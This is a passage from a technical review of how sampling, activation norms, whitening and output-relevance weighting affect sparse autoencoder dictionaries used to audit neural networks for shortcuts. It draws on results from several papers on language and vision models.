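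The same researchers also compared uniform sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen and so favours long vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, the average norm in the sample of 5 million was 29% higher than in the full stream. Farthest-point sampling gave worse reconstruction than uniform sampling, but in 79% of comparisons a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted their firing better.

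One test, which resembles an audit for shortcuts, removes a few latents related to an unwanted cue and measures how much less a classifier then relies on that cue. With BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B and 5 million activations, farthest-point sampling scored 0.09 lower than uniform sampling on average.

That is some evidence against this rule, but the test is noisy. In one Qwen3 8B dictionary trained on uniform samples, the score fell from 0.27 with 5 million activations to −0.01 with 500 million. In another Qwen3 dictionary, an average of 63 latents fired per token with farthest-point sampling and 86 with uniform sampling, and this difference in sparsity could explain part of the difference in reconstruction.

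### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether drawing water patches ten times as often helps a dictionary learn a latent for water, an auditor could train dictionaries with uniform sampling, with oversampling alone, and with oversampling plus importance weights that correct for it. If both oversampled versions find water more often than the uniform one, seeing more examples is enough. If only the uncorrected version does, the improvement comes from the extra weight that oversampling gives water in the loss.

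The paper on data budgets gives a theoretical reason to include the corrected version. It proves that a dictionary trained on a random subsample approaches the same latents as one trained on all the data if three conditions hold: both are trained to minimize the same average loss, training finds the optimum, and only one set of latents is optimal. Uncorrected weighting breaks the first condition, so the latents it finds can differ however much data there is. The variation between seeds casts doubt on the other two.

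She needs several seeds for each rule, and the same set of seeds for all three. If oversampling always produced a water latent and uniform sampling never did, four seeds per rule would be enough, because that split would occur by chance at most once in 70 times. But if the latent appeared in 50% of uniform dictionaries and 70% of oversampled ones, she would need about 90 dictionaries per rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If she also matches latents between rules, she should compare that match rate with the match rate between seeds under the same rule.

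Dictionaries trained under different rules for choosing or weighting activations should have the same number of training steps, batch size and average number of firing latents. The number of distinct activations should also match as closely as possible, because oversampling a small group repeats its members, and Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 that avoiding repeated data was important for good results. The best learning rate may differ between rules, so each rule should get the same amount of tuning.

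Comparing sampling rules requires a separate control for dead latents, because oversampling water patches moves the average activation, which can change how many latents die at the start. Each dictionary should therefore begin with its bias at the centre of its own training sample, and all should use the same remedy for dead latents. Resampling is a poor choice here because it adds a second sampling rule, based on the loss. After training, the researcher should count each dictionary's dead latents over the same long window of ordinary activations. If one rule leaves 30% fewer live latents, a smaller dictionary trained on uniformly sampled activations, with the same number of live latents, would show whether lost capacity explains the result.

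Finally, she should test all the dictionaries on the same held-out images, drawn without the oversampling, and decide beforehand what score a latent needs to count as detecting water. Average reconstruction error can't replace this test, because it can level off while most of the latents are still changing.

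## Experiments on activation norm

Squared error grows with the square of an activation's norm, so a dictionary can reach a low average error mainly by accurately reconstructing a few activations with very large norms. This can happen even when every activation is equally likely to be sampled, and sampling by norm without a correction would make the imbalance worse.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

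In many transformers, the longest activation vectors are long because a few of the numbers in them are extremely large. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call such a number a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for its layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 numbers were massive. The largest was about 2,600 and the median about 0.2, so the square of the largest was about 170 million times the square of the median. The massive activations always appeared in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

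These values hardly depend on the text, but the model performs much worse without them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero, average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the values act as constants, which the model stores on tokens with little meaning of their own.

The constants affect attention, the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. Tokens with massive values usually become attention sinks, which receive much of the attention weight regardless of the text's content. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive values to one or two early blocks of the network. Every later block adds its output to the same running total, so the values persist until a late block adds their negatives. Changing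 how the network normalises its activations can suppress the massive values without removing the sinks or making the model worse at predicting text.

The activations with the most influence on squared error can therefore contain very little information about the text.

### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how massive activations affect sparse dictionaries. They collected activations from the middle layer of ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, usually with five random seeds per model. In these layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

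Such a direction can make a dictionary look much better than it is. Let $V$ be the total variance of the activations and $w_1$ the dominant direction's share of it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the average squared error is the sum of an error $E_\parallel$ along that direction and an error $E_\perp$ in all the others. The unexplained fractions of the variance are $F_\parallel = E_\parallel/(w_1V)$ along the dominant direction and $F_\perp = E_\perp/((1-w_1)V)$ outside it, so the overall unexplained fraction is

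$$F = \frac{E_\parallel + E_\perp}{V} = w_1F_\parallel + (1-w_1)F_\perp$$

A dictionary reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, which makes $F_\parallel$ close to zero. Then

$$\frac{F_\perp}{F} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The dictionary explains 99.96% of all variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The formula was accurate to within 0.2% for every model Delisle and Tan tested it on.

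| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained, outside it | Top 50 latents shared between seeds | All latents shared between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 6% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 40% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 87% | 58% |
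| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92% | 58% |

Delisle and Tan cut their texts to at most 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common. When they tested a published dictionary for Pythia-160M, the dominant direction accounted for 88% of the variance with 128-token texts but only 33% with texts of 2,049 tokens, and the factor fell from 8.1 to 1.5. The size of the problem therefore depends partly on how the designer divides the corpus.

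Even the score outside the dominant direction would hardly change if a rare shortcut were missing.

### Why the top-ranked latents change between seeds

The last two columns of the table cover the latents an auditor would probably inspect first. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as shared if a dictionary trained from another seed had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents were not shared, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. In seven of the ten models, the top 50 were shared less often than latents in the dictionary as a whole. The two Gemma models showed the opposite pattern.

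The cause is that TopK allows many equally good ways to rebuild one direction. Suppose an activation is $a\,v$, where $v$ is the dominant direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Two latents can rebuild the activation exactly with the directions

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\,v \pm \sin\theta\,u$$

if each has the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because the parts along $u$ cancel. Any $u$ and any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees work equally well, so different seeds lead to different pairs.

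When one of the two latents is set to zero, nothing cancels the other's part along $u$. At $\theta = 60°$, this adds an error of $0.75a^2$ outside the dominant direction, which is very large when $a$ is large. The latent then ranks as highly important, although $u$ was arbitrary. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

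Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such latents per dictionary, about 1% of the live ones. An L1 penalty discourages them, because the two latents' values sum to $a/\cos\theta$, while a single latent along $v$ would have a value of only $a$. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of reproducible latents in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost the same sparsity and reconstruction error. But the penalty did not free latents for other features. The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300, and most of them now recurred between seeds.

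### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from every activation, train the dictionary on the remainder, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the models where the top latents had been unusually unstable, the proportion of the top 50 latents that were shared rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%.

The dictionaries also reconstructed the other directions better, but usually not by much. Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33.0% to 21.8%, and by only 1–5% in the other models. The small gains are less surprising given that the dominant direction accounted for under 0.3% of the total error by the end of ordinary training, so it distorted the final loss far less than it distorted the score.

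Qwen-2.5-7B is different because its long activations are also badly reconstructed outside the dominant direction. These activations come from 1.9% of tokens but account for about a quarter of the error there. On these tokens, the ordinary dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the dominant direction.

Across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of latents recurred between seeds after the change, about the same as before. Classifiers that used 20 latents to sort texts by sentiment or topic changed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Explanations of the top latents written by language models predicted when those latents fired better than before in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, there was no instability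 to fix.

An auditor with an existing dictionary may not need to retrain it. Delisle and Tan also kept the ordinary dictionaries and excluded from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was at least 0.01. This removed 1–4% of live latents, and 78–96% of the new top 50 recurred between seeds. They also tested whether editing latents could switch a verb between singular and plural. The old top 50 never worked on GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. The new top 50 worked in 9% of cases on GPT-2 and 32% on Pythia-1.4B, compared with 7% and 38% for the top latents of the retrained dictionaries. Much of the benefit therefore came from selecting different latents in the existing dictionary.

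### Dropping tokens

The simplest way to deal with massive activations is to exclude the tokens that have them. Dropping the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. The share remained almost unchanged in Qwen-2.5-7B, at 99.7%, and was still 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In such models, massive values also occur at later positions.

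The result also depends on whether each text begins with a start marker. Without the marker, dropping the first position in Llama-3.1-8B left 91% of the variance in the dominant direction. Dropping the marker loses no information about the text, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens and the marker comes first. If there is no marker, dropping the first position discards a real word.

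A norm filter can remove high-norm activations wherever they occur. The Qwen team doesn't report the cutoff it used for Qwen-Scope, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations and reduced the ratio of the two error scores, which had been between 92 and 220, to about 1.03.

They also trained new dictionaries with a filter at ten times the median and compared them with other methods on ordinary tokens. The table shows what fraction of the variance outside the dominant direction each dictionary left unexplained on those tokens.

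| Training method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.6% | 22.9% | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| Long activations filtered out | 13.4% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| Dominant direction removed | 13.4% | 22.7% | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 22.7% | 22.8% | 20.0% |

Removing long activations from the training data barely improved the dictionaries on ordinary tokens in three models and made them worse in Qwen-2.5-7B. Long activations therefore did not take much capacity away from ordinary ones, except perhaps in Qwen-2.5-7B, where removing them was not the right remedy. The filtered dictionaries did very badly on the long activations themselves. In GPT-2, their average error outside the dominant direction was 77 times the variance there.

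### Rescaling and whitening

Dividing all activations by the same number, as Lieberum and colleagues do, leaves their relative influence unchanged. It affects which features the dictionary favours only by changing how small a feature can be before the sparsity penalty outweighs its benefit to reconstruction.

Scaling every activation vector to length one makes the loss depend on relative error. This favours features that make up a large part of the activations they appear in, even if those activations are short, and gives less weight to features that appear mainly in long activations. Gao and colleagues point out that later layers of GPT-2 normalise activations before using them, which is a good reason for this choice. *Size Doesn't Matter* supports the idea with an experiment in which swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as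 swapping their norms.

The same paper tested an encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity, so that norm has less influence on which latents fire. Latents found only by a standard SAE fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest, compared with 4.7 times for those found only by the new design. The researchers conclude that the standard SAE was devoting latents to length instead of content. But they changed the firing rule rather than the loss weights, so the result does not show what unit-length training would achieve.

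Delisle and Tan's direct comparison gives little support for scaling activations to unit length. On GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, this scaling left the error outside the dominant direction almost unchanged. On Qwen-2.5-7B, subtracting each vector's mean entry before scaling raised this error from 32% to 47% and made the model's predictions worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dictionaries trained on normalised activations, because it scored all dictionaries at the original scale, while these were trained to minimise a different average error.

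Simon and colleagues point out that with TopK and no bias, the length of an activation doesn't affect which latents fire, because lengthening it multiplies every latent's input by the same factor. BatchTopK compares latent values across a batch, so more latents can fire for a long activation, leaving fewer for shorter ones. Scaling all activations to unit length would remove that advantage.

Whitening goes further and divides each principal component of the activations by its standard deviation, so that every direction has equal variance. This gives more weight to low-variance directions, which may contain rare or weak features but may also contain noise.

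In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. Whitening raised the average accuracy of classifiers limited to one latent from about 75% to 81% with both ReLU and TopK. In a test of removing unwanted cues, such as gender from a classifier of professions, whitening raised the score from 0.18 to 0.27 with ReLU but did not improve the TopK score, which was 0.31 without it. Whitening also reduced explained variance by about 5%.

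These gains may not come from weighting. Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they calculate the reconstruction loss, so errors in each direction count as much as they would without whitening. Whitening instead changes the encoder's input and the space in which the sparsity penalty applies.

Delisle and Tan undid the whitening only after training, so their version does change the weights. In Qwen-2.5-7B it worked about as well as removing the dominant direction. But to avoid dividing by tiny numbers, they added a constant equal to a ten-thousandth of the largest variance. Given the variance shares above, at most about a dozen of the other 3,583 directions can have a variance above that constant. So whitening mostly shrank the dominant direction in this model, and the good result is little evidence about the effect of giving weak directions equal weight.

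### High-norm patches in image models

Some vision transformers also have extremely long activations. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports them in DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. About 2% of its patches had activations roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches closely resembled their neighbours and often lay in uniform areas of background. In an image of 196 patches, four such activations would account for about two-thirds of the total squared length.

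That might sound useful to an auditor looking for a background shortcut, but the long activations contain little information about the patches they belong to. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch activations to test what they represent:

| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 18.6% | 84.9% |
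| Type of scene (SUN) | 37.7% | 78.5% |

The high-norm activations also predicted the pixels of their own patch less well. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model discards the local content of redundant patches and reuses their activations to store information about the whole image. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, a high-norm activation on a patch of open water might represent the species of duck. Weighting by norm would then favour background positions, but not information about the water. An auditor who saw a latent fire there could wrongly conclude that it represents water.

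Excluding the long activations is also risky. The scores for scenes suggest that these activations can contain information about the background as a whole, which a filtered dictionary might miss. It is less clear whether the model uses this information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than ten neurons seemed to drive the long activations in one layer of OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Switching off these neurons reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by about 20%. Moving their output to an extra token outside the image left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%, so the model needs the long activations but does not need them to be on the background.

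Vision models may need only a constant from their long patch activations, as language models do. Darcet and colleagues removed these activations by training models with registers, extra tokens that can take over the same role. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all the register activations in such models with their averages over many images, which erased anything specific to the current image. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence that those models can classify images without the image-specific information in their registers, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of long patch activations or of tasks other than ImageNet.

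Delisle and Tan's experiment on a smaller DINOv2 model shows that the scoring problem also occurs with images. The dominant direction accounted for 96% of the variance in patch activations. A BatchTopK dictionary left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. Removing the direction before training reduced the 34% only to 33%, and the share of latents that recurred between seeds fell from 29% to 17%. With registers, the dominant direction accounted for only about 4% of the variance, and the two scores were nearly equal. The dictionaries were trained on only 512 small images, so the reproducibility results are tentative.

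An auditor should check whether a vision transformer has unusually long activations before choosing a remedy. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive values in CLIP and DINOv2 but not in MAE, another image model. A fixed percentile is a poor test for unusually long activations. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the longest 2% of each model's activations, and a filter based on that rule would discard 2% of patches even from a model with no unusual ones. If a model has a separate group of long activations, training a second dictionary on them is safer than leaving them out. The auditor can then study the ordinary patches without losing whatever the model stores in the others.

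## Experiments on output relevance

The length of an activation is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to GPT-2's activations and measured how much better or worse the model predicted the next token. The length of the added vector was only weakly correlated with the change, and vectors of similar length could differ a thousandfold in their effect, depending on their direction. Squared error penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction, so a dictionary can use latents to represent differences in the model's activations that have little effect on its predictions.

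The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim wants the features in a dictionary to be properties of the model, not of the dataset. Heimersheim accepts that an SAE will miss concepts that never appear in its training text, but objects to an SAE having a latent for a concept only because the concept is common in that text and not because the model uses it. Training the SAE on the model's own training data wouldn't fully solve this, since a model needn't use everything that is common in its data.

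Several methods try to find features that the model uses by taking into account output relevance, an estimate of how much an activation or a direction changes the model's output.

### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE (g-SAE) changes the TopK rule. Let $z$ hold the latents' values before selection, and let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the cross-entropy loss of the language model, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The g-SAE keeps the latents in the set

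$$K = \mathrm{TopK}\left(z + \beta\, z \circ \left|W_{dec}^{\top}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\right|\right)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. For latent $j$ with decoder direction $d_j$, the score is $z_j\,(1 + \beta\,|d_j \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}|)$. The product $z_j\,|d_j \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}|$ estimates how much the model's loss would change if the latent were switched off. A selected latent then contributes its ordinary value $z_j$ to the reconstruction.

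Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000, a moderate value given how small the gradient term is. The average size of $d_j \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ in their samples of latents was between 0.00002 and 0.00003, so the gradient typically multiplies a latent's score by three or four. A latent with no estimated effect can still fire if its value is three or four times as high as its competitors'.

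A g-SAE still trains on reconstruction error, and every activation has the same chance of entering training. The gradient affects what the dictionary learns only by helping to select which latents fire on each activation, because latents that are not selected get no update from it. Experiments with g-SAEs therefore test the effect of changing which latents fire rather than which activations are sampled.

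The main experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small and about 14 million tokens. With 32 active latents, 34% of the g-SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an SAE trained end to end (a method described below). But Olmo and colleagues counted a latent as dead after only five batches without firing, so some of these latents may fire rarely. The g-SAE's reconstruction error was about the same as TopK's, and its reconstructions degraded the model's predictions slightly less when they replaced the original activations.

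The larger difference was in steering. The researchers took each latent's direction, found the output tokens it points towards most strongly, added the direction to unrelated activations and measured how much more probable those tokens became. The average increase was more than five times as large for g-SAE latents as for TopK latents, with less effect on other tokens. The strongest latents of both kinds were about equally strong, but the averages differed because the g-SAE had fewer latents that did nothing. Three human raters, who didn't know which SAE a latent came from, found the two kinds similarly easy to interpret.

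This is good evidence that the g-SAE learns directions with more influence on the next token. It is weaker evidence about missing features, because the test selects tokens by projecting each latent directly onto the output. A latent that later layers use in some other way would look useless in this test, even though it may be the kind an auditor wants to find.

### Training on the model's predictions

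End-to-end training makes output relevance part of the loss. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary SAEs are trained on the wrong objective, because the features that most reduce squared error may not be the ones that best explain the model's behaviour. In their method, the reconstruction replaces the original activation and runs through the rest of the frozen network. The loss has a sparsity penalty and a KL divergence term, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones, but no term for error in reconstructing the activation.

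That freedom creates a risk that the reconstruction could lead to the right prediction through different computations in the later layers than the original activation does. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a "downstream" version, which adds the squared error in the activations of all later layers to the training loss. The table compares three SAEs for the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small. These SAEs were chosen because they harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

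| Training loss | Latents firing per token | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output probabilities | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output probabilities and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new versions explain the predictions with far fewer latents at a time, though training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long. As Braun and colleagues feared, the version trained only on output probabilities produces reconstructions that lead to very different activations in later layers. Two runs of it with different random seeds also learn quite different latents. Both problems are much smaller in the downstream version.

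Braun and colleagues count the smaller number of live latents as an advantage. The advantage is less clear for an auditor, because the downstream SAE has 11,000 fewer live latents than the ordinary SAE, and some of the lost latents may have represented information in the model that rarely affects its output. The researchers give one example, in which the ordinary SAE faithfully represents a direction with little effect on predictions and the downstream SAE does not.

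### Doubts about end-to-end features

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added latents from Braun and colleagues' SAEs to activations and measured how much the output changed. Among SAEs with about 30 active latents, latents from the SAEs trained only on output probabilities changed the next-token probabilities the least. Latents from the downstream version also had less effect than ordinary ones when the additions were small, though the gap narrowed as the additions grew. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if end-to-end training found the features that matter most to the output.

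Olmo and colleagues cite this work for the hypothesis that end-to-end SAEs achieve their goal by exploiting space outside the typical range of activations. Lee and Heimersheim instead suggest that the latents' directions are more isotropic, meaning spread more evenly over all possible directions. The ideas are similar, since an even spread would include many directions that real activations hardly use, but neither paper tests the explanation directly.

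The result is also weaker than it looks, because Lee and Heimersheim added each latent to texts in which it doesn't normally fire, rather than measuring its effect in texts where it does. A latent for Latin verse could strongly affect the model's output on Latin verse but have little effect when added to a recipe.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) bears more directly on the question of shortcuts. Karvonen trained SAEs on reconstruction error, then switched to a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This usually preserved the model's predictions as well as using the mixture throughout. A very low-rank adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit, so much of the damage to predictions from ordinary training seems to come from a simple, easily corrected error rather than a large set of missing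 features.

The SAEs trained with the mixture throughout did worse on several other tests, including the test of removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Karvonen suspects that the order of the data is the cause. End-to-end training has to run whole texts through the model, so it can't shuffle activations, and neighbouring tokens end up in the same batch. But the ordinary SAEs in this comparison were trained on the same text in the same order, so the order can't be the whole explanation. When Karvonen applied the finishing step to existing SAEs, the score for removing cues fell for ReLU SAEs and rose for TopK SAEs.

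In this test, the cue misleads a separate classifier trained on the language model's activations. A cue such as a person's gender can matter a lot to that classifier but have very little effect on the next token, so a loss based on the next token does not specifically favor preserving it. The test therefore doesn't justify concluding that relevance hides shortcuts, but it does show that relevance always depends on the output being considered.

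### Weakly amplified directions

Even for the right output, a loss based on output scores includes weights that researchers did not choose. A model's last layer multiplies the activation by a matrix to produce the logits, the scores it then converts into probabilities, and this matrix amplifies some directions more than others. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) give the example of two directions, one amplified by 100 and the other by 1. An error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error along the second, so an SAE trained on logits will concentrate on the first.

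One experiment tested whether the amplification hides features by training SAEs with and without it on combinations of 16 known directions in eight dimensions, taken two at a time. The score is the average cosine similarity between the known directions and their matched latents.

| Where the features were of similar size | SAE trained on logits | SAE with amplification removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer | 0.50 | 0.84 |
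| In the logits | 0.84 | 0.48 |

In both rows the strongest amplification was 100 times the weakest, and the two SAEs received the same information. Removing the amplification helped when the amplification had distorted the features and hurt when it had evened them out. The weights built into the output can therefore hide features, but an auditor who doesn't know how large the model's features are in each direction can't assume that removing the weights will help.

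With real models, the choice looks like a trade-off. Xiao and Wilson compared removing the amplification with keeping it in 18 settings on three language models. Removing it gave better reconstructions of the activations in all 18 settings, and keeping it gave better reconstructions of the logits in 17.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that errors of the same size can affect the logits by different amounts. It trains an SAE on the rows of a language model's output matrix and adds a penalty for changing the highest logit. This penalty would do little to preserve a cue that mainly affects the second or third most likely token.

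### Replacing variance with relevance

Work on image classifiers had brought relevance into the search for directions before either kind of SAE. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, modified principal component analysis. For an activation $a$ and a direction $u$ of length one, ordinary uncentred analysis looks for the $u$ with the largest average of $(u \cdot a)^2$. Their version, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), maximises

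$$E\left[(u \cdot a)(u \cdot c)\right]$$

where the vector $c$ describes how the model's output responds to each entry of the activation. Suppose activations typically have size 10 along one direction, to which the output doesn't respond, and size 1 along another, to which it responds with a strength of 3. By squared size the first direction wins by 100 to 1. By relevance it loses by 0 to 3.

Several attribution methods can produce the vector $c$. One is layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a class's logit backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the resulting shares can support or oppose a class.

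A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the whole activation space into a few groups of directions. It sets negative relevance to zero, takes the root mean square of each group's relevance over the data, and favours solutions in which no group has very little relevance. Squaring gives more weight to cues that are rare but highly relevant. A cue with a relevance of 10 in 1% of activations has the same root mean square as a cue with a relevance of 1 in all of them, although its plain average is only a tenth as large.

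As with the g-SAE, relevance doesn't affect the sampling. For each class, Chormai and colleagues took 500 images and 20 random positions in each. If a watermark covers 2% of an image, 20 random positions include it about a third of the time, so about 165 of 500 watermarked images would contribute at least one example of it.

The method found shortcuts in VGG16, a standard image network. For the class "basketball", it separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The court is a background cue, like water behind a bird. For "carton", one of four groups responded strongly to watermarks in Chinese characters, a shortcut that earlier researchers had identified. Relevance in this group ranked an image that used the shortcut above one that didn't 90.9% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best cluster from SpRAy, an older method that sorts whole relevance maps.

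Chormai and colleagues pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the non-carton images in a small test of easily confused classes. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark group's contribution from the carton score recovered 3.6 points, while retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8.

These results support using relevance to find shortcuts, but SpRAy uses relevance too, so the comparison doesn't show that plain activations would have missed the watermark. A broader test compared DRSA with a version that ignored the model's response. It removed image patches in the order given by each explanation and measured how quickly the class score fell (lower is better). On VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81, the version without relevance 3.20, and random directions 4.07. On a newer network, NFNet-F0, both versions scored 1.96. DRSA also isn't a sparse dictionary, because it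 can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions.

### No direct test of sampling by relevance

No published experiment seems to sample an SAE's training activations in proportion to their output relevance, though a few recent papers come close.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses rewards to select text from a language model's attempts at reasoning. Each attempt has a reward between −1 and 3. The main set has 1,000 texts with rewards of at least 2 and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5, and excludes those in between. Training does not otherwise use the reward. But each reward applies to a whole response, so every token in a good answer counts equally, whether or not it affected the result.

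*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks directions by the squared sensitivity of the model's output, averaged over 8,000 particle events. The squaring implicitly weights events by relevance, so an event to which the output is ten times as sensitive counts a hundred times as much. The ranking helps to analyse the model but doesn't determine which events the SAE trains on.

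*FineScope* (2025) trains the SAE only on the entries of each activation that respond most to changes in the input, rather than those that most affect the output. An entry can respond strongly to the input and still have no effect on the output.

Whether relevance sampling would hide shortcuts is therefore a question for theory, at least for now.

### Confident predictions

A shortcut that the model uses is relevant by definition, because changing the cue changes the output. Accurate relevance weights should therefore raise its rank among the features that compete for latents. But every practical measure of relevance covers only certain inputs, positions and outputs, and often only very small changes, so an important shortcut can still score close to zero.

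Confident predictions are an important case, because confidence is what a good shortcut produces. Let $\ell_k$ be the logit for class $k$, $p_k$ the probability the model gives it, and $y_k$ a number that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k y_k \ell_k + \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $\ell_k$ is $e^{\ell_k}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, which is $p_k$, so

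$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_k} = p_k - y_k$$

When the model is confident and correct, every entry of $p - y$ is close to zero. The gradient at any earlier layer is this vector multiplied by the derivatives of the logits, so it is also close to zero.

Suppose a simple bird classifier uses two features, the bird's shape $s$ (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and the background $b$ (1 for water, −1 for land). Its waterbird logit is $s + 1.5b$ and its landbird logit is the negative of that, so the background matters more than the bird. The derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ has size $3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The numbers of images match those in the Waterbirds training set.

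| Images | Probability of correct class | Loss gradient for background | Class-logit gradient for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird matches background (4,555) | 0.993 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Bird doesn't match (240) | 0.269 | 2.19 | 1.5 |

The model relies on the background equally in all of these images, and the gradient of the class logit is the same in all of them. But the gradient of the loss is about 109 times smaller in images where the shortcut works than in those where it fails.

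If an auditor samples images in proportion to the loss gradient, the matching images appear about a sixth as often as under uniform sampling, and the 240 mismatched images make up 85% of the sample. That could be useful in this dataset, because the mismatched images expose the shortcut. But it depends on the model misclassifying them. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, so its loss gradients on the mismatched images would probably be small too. It would be safer to base the weights on held-out images.

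The main danger is a shortcut that never fails in the sample, because sampling by gradient gives the dictionary fewer examples of a shortcut the better it works. Suppose that 1% of images have a watermark that raises the probability of the correct class to 0.993, while the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the other images. If the logits are equally sensitive in both groups, loss gradients are about 45 times smaller for the watermarked images, and sampling by gradient cuts their share from 1% to about 0.02%.

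The g-SAE uses the same gradient but largely avoids this problem. With two classes, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient term equally for every latent in an activation. The selection then becomes closer to ordinary TopK, which ranks latents by value, and a water latent loses only the extra score the gradient term would have given it.

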